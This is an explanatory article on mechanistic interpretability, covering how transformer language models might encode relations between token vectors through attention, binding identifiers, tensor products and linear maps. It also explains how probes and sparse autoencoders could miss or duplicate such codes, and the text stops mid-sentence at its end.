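# How transformer language models encode relations between token vectors, and how far people can understand the encoding

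## What a relation between token vectors is, and what understanding it would require

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The design dates from 2017, and nearly all large language models descend from it. The model represents the text only as vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token, but its predictions depend on how the words relate to each other. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives this example: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer "Ann" reliably, a model needs some record that Ann goes with pie and Pete with jam. A list of the words in the text would not be enough, because it would include both names and both foods.

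A relation between token vectors is whatever in the model makes its output depend on two tokens jointly, beyond what each contributes alone. Suppose a text links Ann, rather than Pete, to a pie, and the model must name the person linked to the pie. If the two names are swapped, the right answer changes from Ann to Pete, although the words are the same. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, want to know where a model stores such a relation and whether a person could read it.

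### From text to token vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words as single tokens but splits rarer words into fragments that may not mean anything. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which becomes "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with about seven billion parameters.

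Each token in the vocabulary has its own starting vector, the embedding, which in Llama-2-7b is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7b), and each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at a position the residual stream. A token vector is the value of that sum at one position and one layer, so the vector for "pie" after ten layers may hold a good deal of information that did not come from the word "pie".

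A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. In the original design it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

and the units in the middle of this calculation are the network's neurons. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, one layer turns the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into

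$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(i), \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \text{MLP}(x_i'),$$

where the sum runs over attention heads, small units that work in parallel. After the last layer a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Since the MLP sees one position at a time, anything that the vector for "pie" contains about Ann must have arrived through attention.

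### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define attention as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

It is easier to follow for one head at one position. The head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It multiplies the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by two other matrices to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. Then it takes the dot product of the query with each key and scales it:

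$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the queries and keys, 64 in the original model, against 512 for the token vectors. The division keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{head}(i) = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

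The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It stops a position from receiving anything from later tokens, which include the token the model is trained to predict at that position.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs. Substituting the definitions gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \,(W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j.$$

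The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the query-key circuit, which scores how strongly position $i$ should attend to position $j$. The product $W_O W_V$ is the output-value circuit, which determines what the head copies from $j$ once it attends there. Suppose that at the end of the question a head attends to the "Ann" position and copies the name forward. Its output-value circuit would have copied "Pete" just as well if the head had attended to that position. The head copies Ann rather than Pete because of the query-key scores, so a description that covers only the copying leaves out how the name was selected.

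The split between the query-key and output-value circuits also limits what one head can do. In small one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that had learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". From "in" or "at", such a head attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The query-key circuit compares only "keep" with the preposition, and the output-value circuit links only "keep" with the predicted word. Because no part of the head handles all three words, it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Relations among three items generally need several heads or layers.

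### Word order, and entities that span several tokens

These formulas contain no term for word order. For one head reading from the last position, the output is a weighted average of the earlier values, so reordering the earlier vectors doesn't change it. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains that a one-layer model without position information therefore produces the same output at the last position for every ordering of the tokens before it. Such a model would give the same answer to "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" as after "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie", so at least one of the two answers would be wrong.

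So position has to affect the vectors, or at least the scores. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which change the query and key maps according to position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes that position can affect a score in those models without appearing in the token vectors.

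With a causal mask, depth also gives a model information about token order. In the sequence (a, b, c), the position holding "a" receives information only from "a", while the position holding "b" receives it from both. In (b, a, c), the reverse is true. After one layer, the vectors for "a" and "b" differ between the two sequences, so a second layer can distinguish the sequences. Irie points to models of 12, 24 and 42 layers that performed well in 2019 without explicit position encoding.

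A second complication is that the model represents some single words and names, such as "northeastern" or "Miles Davis", as several vectors. A relation such as the one between Miles Davis and the trumpet therefore holds between sets of vectors. Researchers often use the last token's vector to represent the whole word or name, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens' vectors from using information from later tokens. In "Space Needle", for example, the vector for "Space" is computed without "Needle", so it might belong to Space Jam or a space station. *From Tokens to Words (2024)* reports that the last token's vector can usually be decoded as the full word after three to five layers, but that this decoding never succeeds for 23% of multi-token words.

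*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how a word's fragments combine. In Llama-2-7b, attention in the second layer carries a weak signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, and the MLP in the same layer merges that signal with the information already there. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and MLPs play the same roles in twelve models, though the process is spread over one to ten layers. Even a single word, when split into fragments, therefore depends on a small relation between token vectors.

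### Three kinds of relation

The word "relation" covers at least three things that a model has to handle differently.

Some relations are facts that the model stored during training. The text "Miles Davis played the" does not contain the word "trumpet", so the link must come from the model's parameters. Other relations are stated in the text, such as that Ann loves pie. Experimenters choose the names and foods at random so that nothing in training favours Ann over Pete as a lover of pie, and the model must form the link while it processes the text. Researchers call this binding, and they call the items that one clause links, such as Ann and pie, an entity group. The third kind of relation is structural: which word comes before which, which clause is second, which noun is the subject of "loves".

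Real sentences mix these kinds of relation. A model needs structure to work out that "Ann loves pie" links Ann to pie and not to jam. In "Miles Davis plays the violin. What does Miles Davis play?", the stored fact that Davis played the trumpet competes with the stated link to the violin. An experiment that doesn't hold two of the kinds fixed can easily attribute an effect to the wrong kind.

### Three places a relation could be

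The simplest place to encode a relation is within one vector. If an attention head copies information from "Ann" to "pie", the vector at "pie" then holds information about both. Information can't be copied from "pie" to "Ann", because "Ann" comes first and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. Holding information about both is not quite enough to encode the relation between them. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that if a network simply adds a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, the result is the same for a duck perched on a capybara as for a capybara perched on a duck. A one-vector code also needs to mark which item has which role, and there are several mathematical proposals for doing this.

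A relation could instead be encoded in how two vectors compare. The two might carry the same arbitrary mark, like the halves of a cloakroom ticket. Or one might be a fixed transformation of the other, $t_i \approx A t_j + b$, with a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ specific to the relation. Someone who examined only one of the vectors could miss the relation.

The third place is the weights that make the comparison. One of the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had learned to predict "nes" as a likely continuation of "K" when "Israel" appeared earlier, as in Knesset. The embeddings of "Israel" and "K" are the same in every text. A large entry in a head's query-key circuit and another in its output-value circuit connect them. Weights are attractive to study because they are the same in every context, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in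 a tiny language model*, caution that some large weights may connect components that never interact on real text, and so suggest a function that doesn't exist.

Comparing vectors always involves weights, so the last two places overlap. Asking what would have to change for the relation to change helps separate them. The weights are fixed while the model runs, but the next text may link Ann with jam, so a link stated in the text must be in the vectors, individually or jointly. A stored fact must be in the weights, although the vector at "Davis" may also contain it once the model has recalled it.

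### The basic tools

Most work on token vectors assumes that each is a weighted sum of feature vectors, directions that each stand for one property or concept:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i.$$

If the directions are perpendicular and of length one, the dot product of $x$ with $v_i$ returns exactly $a_i$, the strength of that feature. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions. It has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and storing more features than dimensions in this way is superposition. The price is interference:

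$$x \cdot v_j = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64. With twenty other features active at strength one, the error in reading $a_j$ is about 0.07, which is tolerable. The error would be too large with thousands active, so the scheme works only if most features are absent most of the time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to look for these directions. It is trained to rebuild each token vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which tests whether a limited stock of reusable directions is enough to reconstruct the vectors. Because it works on one vector at a time, a relation that appears only when two vectors are compared may leave no entry that a person could recognise.

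Researchers disagree about whether such dictionaries are needed. Early work, including Anthropic (2023), found that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) suggested superposition as one possible cause. In late 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimated that about 90% of neurons in one language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied that the number of neurons a model needs per token still rises steeply with size, from about 14,000 to 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family. This dispute is about neurons inside the MLP, whereas token vectors are in the residual stream. Individual coordinates have no special meaning there, because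 one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts superposition in the neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream. Directions remain the natural unit for describing relations between token vectors, whoever is right about neurons.

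A probe is a small model trained to read a property from token vectors. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to recover nearby tokens from the vector at a given position. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. A probe tests whether a simple model can extract information from the vectors, not whether the transformer uses that information. Wattenberg and Viégas give a hypothetical case in which a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's vector. "Toxic" then has one direction when it is the current word and another when it is the previous word. A probe could classify text well using the second direction even if the model's next word depends mostly on the first.

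Activation patching addresses that gap. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, replaces part of the internal state in one run with the corresponding state from the other, and lets the run finish. This tests whether the replaced part carries information that affects the output. Busigin and Pinter split "poor" into "po" and "or", which the model reassembled well, and "error" into "err" and "or", which it reassembled badly. They then copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Late in the network, the vector at "or" in the "error" run then resembled the one for "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this single replacement closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and the successful one. A comparable replacement on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect, which makes it hard to attribute the result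 to early attention in general.

### Four tests of a description

These tools can produce a lot of true information that nobody understands. To count as comprehensible, a description of how a model encodes a relation should be short enough to state and should predict what the model does on new inputs. It should also name a part of the model such that altering it changes the behaviour in the way described, and it should hold on ordinary text as well as on templates.

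Understanding requires a short description because a complete one can be too long for a person to grasp. Elhage and colleagues could write their one-layer models out as tables of which token promotes which, leaving nothing about the algorithm unexplained. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table for one head has some 2.5 billion entries. They compared understanding a model in this form to understanding a large database, and conceded that nobody could hold the model in their head.

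A short description can also be wrong, and the easiest way to find out is to test its predictions on new inputs. "Answer with the last name mentioned" gets the pie question right but fails when the question is who loves jam. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set a stricter standard by comparing whole probability distributions over the next token, and their simplified model of binding reached 95% agreement with the language model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of single neurons. The judge could tell passages that fire a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The second figure is easier to reach because random text is an easy comparison.

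An intervention should produce the specific change that the description predicts. Deleting part of a network often harms its answers, but the harm reveals little about what the part was for. If a description names the component that ties Ann to pie and Pete to jam, exchanging that component between the two groups should make the model answer "Pete". An unrelated answer, such as "Tuesday", would show only that the exchange had broken something. Interventions usually succeed only partly, as with the 53% above, and a description should include the figure.

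Most of this work uses templates such as "Ann loves pie", which let an experimenter change one thing at a time. Templates also allow shortcuts that would not work in ordinary prose. Busigin and Pinter tested a probe for successful word assembly on natural text, where it did slightly better than on isolated words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested their account on much longer inputs, with open-ended text between the entity groups. The experimenters still inserted the clauses that contain the links, so this test falls somewhere between a template and ordinary prose.

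## Mathematical proposals for encoding relations in vectors

Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector can't record which animal is perched on the other. If the duck vector is $d=(1,0)$ and the capybara vector is $c=(0,1)$, the sum is $(1,1)$ in both scenes. The same problem occurs in any number of dimensions, because $d+c=c+d$. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that a sum of concept vectors would also be the same for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and debated it long before transformers existed.

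### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with neural networks. They considered the obvious fix of including each item's role in its feature. "John loves Mary" then becomes the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}, and "Mary loves John" becomes {Mary-subject, loves, John-object}. The same method distinguishes the two animal scenes, with one feature for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath.

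The repair fails when a sentence has two clauses. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", the set contains John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, and both verbs. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" gives the same set, because the set doesn't record whether Mary is loved or hated. A richer feature, such as "agent who loves Mary", would distinguish the two sentences, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called a "grotesque explosion of primitives".

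They also argued from what they called systematicity. Anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. This is to be expected if the two thoughts share parts, but it is hard to explain if "John-subject" and "John-object" are separate primitive features with nothing in common except the spelling of their labels.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network could implement a machine that manipulates structured symbols. They thought the explanation would then come from the symbols, and the network would be a kind of hardware. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma: a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so is not an alternative to a language of thought. The dilemma matters less to someone who only wants to interpret a network. A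 network that implemented symbols exactly would probably be easier to describe than most.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a code that began as a response to this attack. It keeps the idea of a feature for each item in each role, but builds every such feature from two reusable vectors. One vector represents the filler, such as the duck, and the other represents the role, such as being on top. Their tensor product is a table of all the products of an entry of one with an entry of the other. The code for a whole structure is the sum of these tables:

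$$T=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i=\sum_i f_i r_i^\top .$$

For the animals, let the roles be $r_{\text{top}}=(1,0)$ and $r_{\text{bot}}=(0,1)$. The two scenes are now different matrices:

$$\text{duck on capybara}=d\,r_{\text{top}}^\top+c\,r_{\text{bot}}^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

$$\text{capybara on duck}=c\,r_{\text{top}}^\top+d\,r_{\text{bot}}^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

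Multiplying the matrix by $r_{\text{top}}$, a step called unbinding, gives the animal on top. The first scene gives $(1,0)$, the duck, and the second gives $(0,1)$, the capybara.

It worked cleanly here because the role vectors are perpendicular. Suppose instead that $r_{\text{bot}}=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which leans towards $r_{\text{top}}$. The duck on the capybara becomes

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad T\,r_{\text{top}}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

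which is the duck with 0.6 of a capybara mixed in. Smolensky called this intrusion and proved that, for role vectors of equal length, its size is the cosine of the angle between them. He also proved that the error is avoidable whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. For each role there is then a vector whose dot product is one with that role and zero with the rest. For the top role here it is $u=(1,\,-0.75)$, and $Tu=(1,0)$ recovers the duck exactly.

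Role vectors can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many dimensions as roles. With more roles, the code degrades gradually as errors from other bindings, called intrusions, enter the result. For random role vectors in $N$ dimensions, the typical intrusion shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. The number of bindings grows as $\sqrt N$ if the limit is the point where the intrusions add up to the size of the right answer. Smolensky's formula puts this limit at about 13 bindings for 100 dimensions and 26 for 400, which is cautious because it adds the sizes of the errors as if none of them cancelled.

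Does this answer the two-clause objection? Not with simple roles. Take "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" and use only a subject role and an object role. The sum is

$$(\text{Ann}+\text{Pete})\otimes r_{\text{subj}}+(\text{pie}+\text{jam})\otimes r_{\text{obj}},$$

and it stays the same if Ann and Pete swap foods. Roles specific to a verb, such as the subject of "loves", would separate loving from hating but are no help here, where both clauses have the same verb. The roles have to be more elaborate. Smolensky's scheme allows products of three or more vectors, so one could multiply each item by a role vector and then by a vector for its clause. It also lets a filler serve as a role, so that $\text{Ann}\otimes\text{pie}+\text{Pete}\otimes\text{jam}$ records the pairs directly, and multiplying by the pie vector returns Ann (provided the food vectors are perpendicular and of length one). Either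 way, the code no longer needs a new primitive for each sentence.

The algebra also partly explains systematicity, since any filler can be multiplied by any role. But a trained network need not use the same duck vector in both places. Smolensky wanted to combine structured representations with the usual connectionist processing, in which many soft constraints act in parallel. He expected a network that only implemented symbols to be as brittle as older symbolic AI.

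The drawback of a tensor product is its size, which is the filler dimension times the role dimension. Binding two 4,096-dimensional vectors produces about 16.8 million numbers, whereas a token vector in Llama-2-7b has 4,096. Even encoding only two roles and two clauses, with two dimensions for the roles and two for the clauses, would multiply the size by four.

### Fitting the relation into one vector

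Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later work on vector codes as a set of tricks for avoiding the longer vectors that tensor products create. These methods are called vector symbolic architectures. Most compress the product back to the length of the original vectors, which makes unbinding approximate. *Attention as Binding* (2025) argues that this fixed length makes them a more natural match for transformers, whose layers all read and write vectors of the same size.

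A second approach never forms the product. Additive matrix binding transforms each item by a matrix that belongs to its role, and then adds:

$$r=Ax+By.$$

If we apply $A$ to the vector for the animal on top and $B$ to the vector for the one underneath, the two scenes become $Ad+Bc$ and $Ac+Bd$, which generally differ. If the feature vectors $v_i$ are nearly perpendicular and $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, then all the vectors $Av_i$ and $Bv_i$ are also nearly perpendicular. The dot product of $r$ with $Av_i$ therefore approximately measures how strongly feature $i$ is present in the item on top.

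Storing more items in the vector requires no extra dimensions, but it increases the reading error. In 4,096 dimensions, the error is about 0.07 for twenty active features, about 0.10 for two items with twenty features each, and about 0.22 for ten such items.

Additive binding also resembles attention. A head that attends from position $i$ to position $j$ multiplies $x_j$ by a matrix $A$ and adds the result to the vector at $i$, which gives something like $x_i+Ax_j$. Wattenberg and Viégas think of each such matrix as a slot that the layer writes into. They qualify the comparison because a single head's matrix can pass on only a small part of a vector, transformers include nonlinear steps, and the outputs of different heads are not guaranteed to stay separate.

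Tensor products and additive binding look like rival theories. For a fixed set of roles they are the same one. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, work with a tensor product that a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ turn into an ordinary vector:

$$h=W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big)+b .$$

Here "vec" stacks the columns of a matrix into one long vector. The columns of $f r^\top$ are just copies of $f$, scaled by the entries $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of the role vector. Cut $W$ into blocks $W_1,\dots,W_k$ to match those columns, and

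$$W\,\text{vec}(f r^\top)=r_1W_1f+\dots+r_kW_kf=A_r f,\qquad A_r=\sum_{s=1}^{k} r_sW_s .$$

So each role vector amounts to a matrix, and a scene with $x$ on top of $y$ becomes $A_{\text{top}}x+A_{\text{bot}}y+b$. Conversely, any matrices $A$ and $B$ can be expressed in tensor product form by using $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as the role vectors and placing $A$ and $B$ side by side to make $W$. With two roles, then, no measurement of the vectors could distinguish the two theories. The tensor product adds a constraint only when there are more roles than dimensions in the role vectors, because all the matrices $A_r$ must then be weighted sums of a few shared blocks.

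Circular convolution, which Plate introduced to this field in the 1990s, compresses the product matrix into a vector by adding up the entries along its wrapped diagonals. This can lose information. In the two-dimensional example, convolving an animal with $(1,0)$ leaves it unchanged, and convolving it with $(0,1)$ swaps its coordinates. The duck on the capybara becomes $(1,0)+(1,0)=(2,0)$ and the capybara on the duck becomes $(0,2)$, so the two arrangements still have different codes. But a duck on another duck and a capybara on another capybara both become $(1,1)$, even though their full matrices differ. With random vectors in thousands of dimensions, exact collisions are very unlikely, though small errors remain.

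Additive binding can also handle nested structure. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest representing a node of a tree by $M_1c_1+M_2c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are its two branches, and repeating the rule at each level. Leaving out the verb, "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" becomes

$$M_1M_1\,\text{Ann}+M_1M_2\,\text{pie}+M_2M_1\,\text{Pete}+M_2M_2\,\text{jam}.$$

Because the order of multiplication matters for matrices, these are four separate slots, and swapping the foods changes the result.

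A person looking at any of these compressed vectors would see no structure. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of letters. If A, B and C have the codes 1, 2 and 3, the pair CA can be the readable vector (3, 1). Stretching, rotating and shifting the space makes the numbers unreadable to a person, but the points keep their arrangement and a network can undo the change with one matrix. So an unreadable list of numbers is not evidence that the code is complicated. To read it, a person needs to know $W$ or the role matrices.

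### Marks and pointers across tokens

A transformer need not squeeze a whole scene into one vector, because it keeps a vector for every token. *Attention as Binding* reads attention itself as a soft form of binding and unbinding. The parallel is exact if one leaves out the softmax and the scaling. A head with query $q$ then returns

$$\sum_j (q\cdot k_j)\,v_j=\Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)q .$$

The bracket on the right is a tensor product representation, with the values as fillers and the keys as roles, and the query unbinds it. The softmax sharpens the selection, so poorly matching items contribute less. The model stores the keys and values separately for each position, so they don't all have to fit in one token vector.

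That leaves the question of what makes the right key match. One possibility is a shared identifier, often called a binding ID. There is some matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ that extracts a mark from each token vector, and two tokens belong together when their marks agree:

$$A_{\text{id}}t_i\approx A_{\text{id}}t_j .$$

Ann and pie might both carry the mark $(1,0)$, and Pete and jam the mark $(0,1)$. An attention head whose query contains the pie's mark scores Ann at one and Pete at zero. It also scores the pie at one, so something else in the query has to favour names over foods. The marks have no meaning of their own and could be swapped in the next text. Interventions on language models suggested this code in 2023, before the theory was developed.

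Another possibility is a pointer, which records where the related token is. If $p_j$ is a vector for position $j$, and $A_r$ is a matrix for the relation, then

$$t_i'=t_i+A_r\,p_j .$$

In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", the vector at "pie" could hold a pointer recording that the lover is the first word. Because of the causal mask, only the later of two related tokens can hold a pointer to the other. Pointers and identifiers both refer to a word without copying it, as a page number refers to a passage without quoting it, so they would stay the same if "Amy" replaced "Ann".

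The proposals differ in which relations they can express. Matching marks are symmetric, so they group the duck with the capybara without recording which is on top. A model that used them would also need roles. A pointer has a direction, and its matrix can also distinguish sitting on something from sitting under it. Simple roles record which animal is on top but can't distinguish Ann's clause from Pete's. A model could plausibly use some of each.

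### Offsets and linear maps

A relation could also be encoded in how one vector differs from another. In the simplest version, the difference is a fixed offset, $t_i-t_j\approx b$. In word vectors, for example, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

A fixed offset can't represent every relation. If two musicians both play the trumpet, then both musicians plus $b$ must equal the trumpet, so the musicians have the same vector. A symmetric relation such as "is married to" fares worse, because adding $b$ twice has to lead back to the start, and $b$ must be zero. Allowing a matrix, as in the linear relational map

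$$t_i\approx At_j+b,$$

removes both problems. The matrix can discard whatever distinguishes the two musicians, and it can be a reflection, which undoes itself when applied twice. What no such map can do is return two answers for one input. A musician who plays two instruments needs either a blend of their vectors or a second map.

The model's weights must hold a separate matrix for each relation. A full matrix for vectors of 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million entries, though a simpler matrix may be enough. A fact such as the link between Miles Davis and the trumpet then takes up no room in the token vectors until the model needs it. A fixed matrix suits facts stored in the weights better than facts stated in the text. A matrix for "loves" could map Ann to pie in one text and to jam in the next only if the model had already changed Ann's vector to fit each text, so most of the binding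 would have happened before the model applied the matrix.

### What the codes would do to a search for features

If models use codes like these, searches for feature vectors should go wrong in fairly specific ways. Wattenberg and Viégas worked out several of these in 2024, but called their arguments conjectural and their settings idealized.

They begin with a vector $z=x+Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ are each a sparse sum drawn from the same $m$ features. If $A$ is a random rotation, the vectors $Av_1,\dots,Av_m$ are nearly perpendicular to the originals. Statistically, $z$ then looks like a plain sum drawn from $2m$ unrelated features, and a good sparse autoencoder should return all $2m$ of them:

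$$\{v_1,\dots,v_m,\;Av_1,\dots,Av_m\}.$$

Each concept appears as two features, one for each place in the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features, and a list of three items would produce three features per concept. A person browsing the dictionary would find two duck features and might spend a long time working out how they differ. Because the matrix $A$ would account for all the pairs at once, Wattenberg and Viégas say that a single linear map pairing off many redundant features would be strong evidence for such a code, and later researchers have looked for such a map.

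Products multiply features faster. If the model represents a pair by a compressed outer product, $\pi(xy^\top)$, then expanding $x$ and $y$ gives

$$\pi(xy^\top)=\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,\pi(v_iv_j^\top),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features in $x$ and $y$. There are up to $m^2$ combined features in place of $m$. Ten thousand concepts would give a hundred million combinations. If each concept appears in one vector in ten thousand, a given pair of independent concepts appears in one in a hundred million. Wattenberg and Viégas's example is "inspiring architecture", where each word might be common enough for an autoencoder to learn and the combination too rare. They also see possible signs of such combinations in the dictionary that Anthropic published in 2023. It has a feature for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but they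 found no feature for English prepositions in general.

By the equivalence above, a code with a fixed list of roles yields about one copy of each feature per role. Two roles therefore double the number of features from $m$ to about $2m$, and letting any concept serve as the role for any other squares it to $m^2$. In both cases, the remedy is to factor the long list of features back into fillers and roles. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, take this approach with a model of the board game Othello, in which 192 directions represent 64 squares, each with three possible states.

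Identifiers pose a different problem, because there may be no feature to find. The marks only need to be far apart for different groups, so across many texts they could be effectively random. A dictionary or probe trained on single vectors would then yield nothing to label. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for information that the usual methods miss, either because it is rare or because it exists only in a comparison. They suggest training dictionaries on the differences between token vectors. That should help with relations that appear as offsets, but matching marks cancel when subtracted, so matching identifiers would show up as a difference close to zero.

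The last prediction is that subtracting a direction found by a probe may do little to change the model's behaviour. In the toxicity example from Wattenberg and Viégas, let $v$ be the direction for a toxic current word and $Av$ the direction for a toxic previous word. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, usually a harmless word like "the", will find $Av$. Suppose the model's next word depends on $v$ and $Av$ with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Where both are fully active, subtracting $Av$ to make the model more polite removes only a tenth of the effect. The right correction is some mixture $c_1v+c_2Av$, and finding $c_1$ and $c_2$ requires experiments on the model's behaviour.

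Several studies had already reported that the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for changing it. Echoes would explain this difference, but Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that spurious correlation would too, so it is weak evidence for any particular encoding.

### The argument from architecture

All of these predictions assume that features are directions. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of the transformer makes this unavoidable. The output-value circuits of attention heads are linear maps, and so is the final matrix that turns a vector into scores for the next token. Saurez et al. conclude that any feature that passes through such a linear interface must occupy a subspace that is the same in every context.

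A feature is communicable if it occurs in more than one context and a linear interface can recover its value. There is then a fixed vector $w$ such that $w\cdot h$ gives the feature's output for every token vector $h$. Token vectors from two contexts with the same output can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$, so the relevant information lies in a subspace that depends on $w$ and not on the context. For a feature with $K$ possible values, $K-1$ dimensions are enough, so a yes-or-no feature needs one.

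Much of the conclusion is already in the definition, because the theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover. It does not establish that the features a model uses are of this kind. A linear map can also pass on information that it doesn't decode. For example, if a model stored the days of the week as seven points on a circle, an attention head could carry this encoding to another token position, perhaps squashing the circle into an ellipse, and a later MLP could decode it.

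The invariant direction is a property of the readout, and the code may not share it. Suppose the model represents a duck as $v$ when it is on top and as $Av$ when it is underneath, where $v$ and $Av$ are perpendicular. The readout $w=v+Av$ responds equally strongly to a duck in either position. The theorem holds even though the model has two duck directions, so it is compatible with echo features.

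Saurez and colleagues tested whether the linear readout matters. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. In some runs the model arranged its embeddings in a circular pattern, and then the probe succeeded too. This is good evidence that a network with a nonlinear readout can work without linearly readable features. For ordinary transformers, the evidence for the readout's influence applies mainly to the end of the model, where the final matrix converts vectors into outputs.

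The argument is weakest for relations. The paper's main tests ask for a single label, for example whether "the country of the Eiffel Tower" points towards "France", and none requires keeping two pairs distinct. The paper also says that the theorem may not hold for features that work through query-key routing. A query-key score is a product of two token vectors, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. It is linear in each vector when the other is fixed, but both vary with the text. Whether Ann's mark matches the mark on the pie depends on both vectors, so no fixed direction in either one has to represent the match.

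### What the algebra leaves open

Mathematical analysis shows that adding vectors is not enough to encode relations, that several codes of modest size can encode them, and roughly how many items each code can hold before the errors become serious. The 1988 objection was right about unstructured sets of features, but it doesn't rule out networks that multiply vectors, transform them according to their roles, or compare them.

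It can't identify the code that a trained model uses, and the standard evidence is less decisive than it looks. Zhang and McCoy show that a single tensor product code would produce most of the familiar findings. Take the number sequences 2 1 7 and 2 5 7, which differ only in their second place. Everything else cancels when one subtracts their codes, leaving

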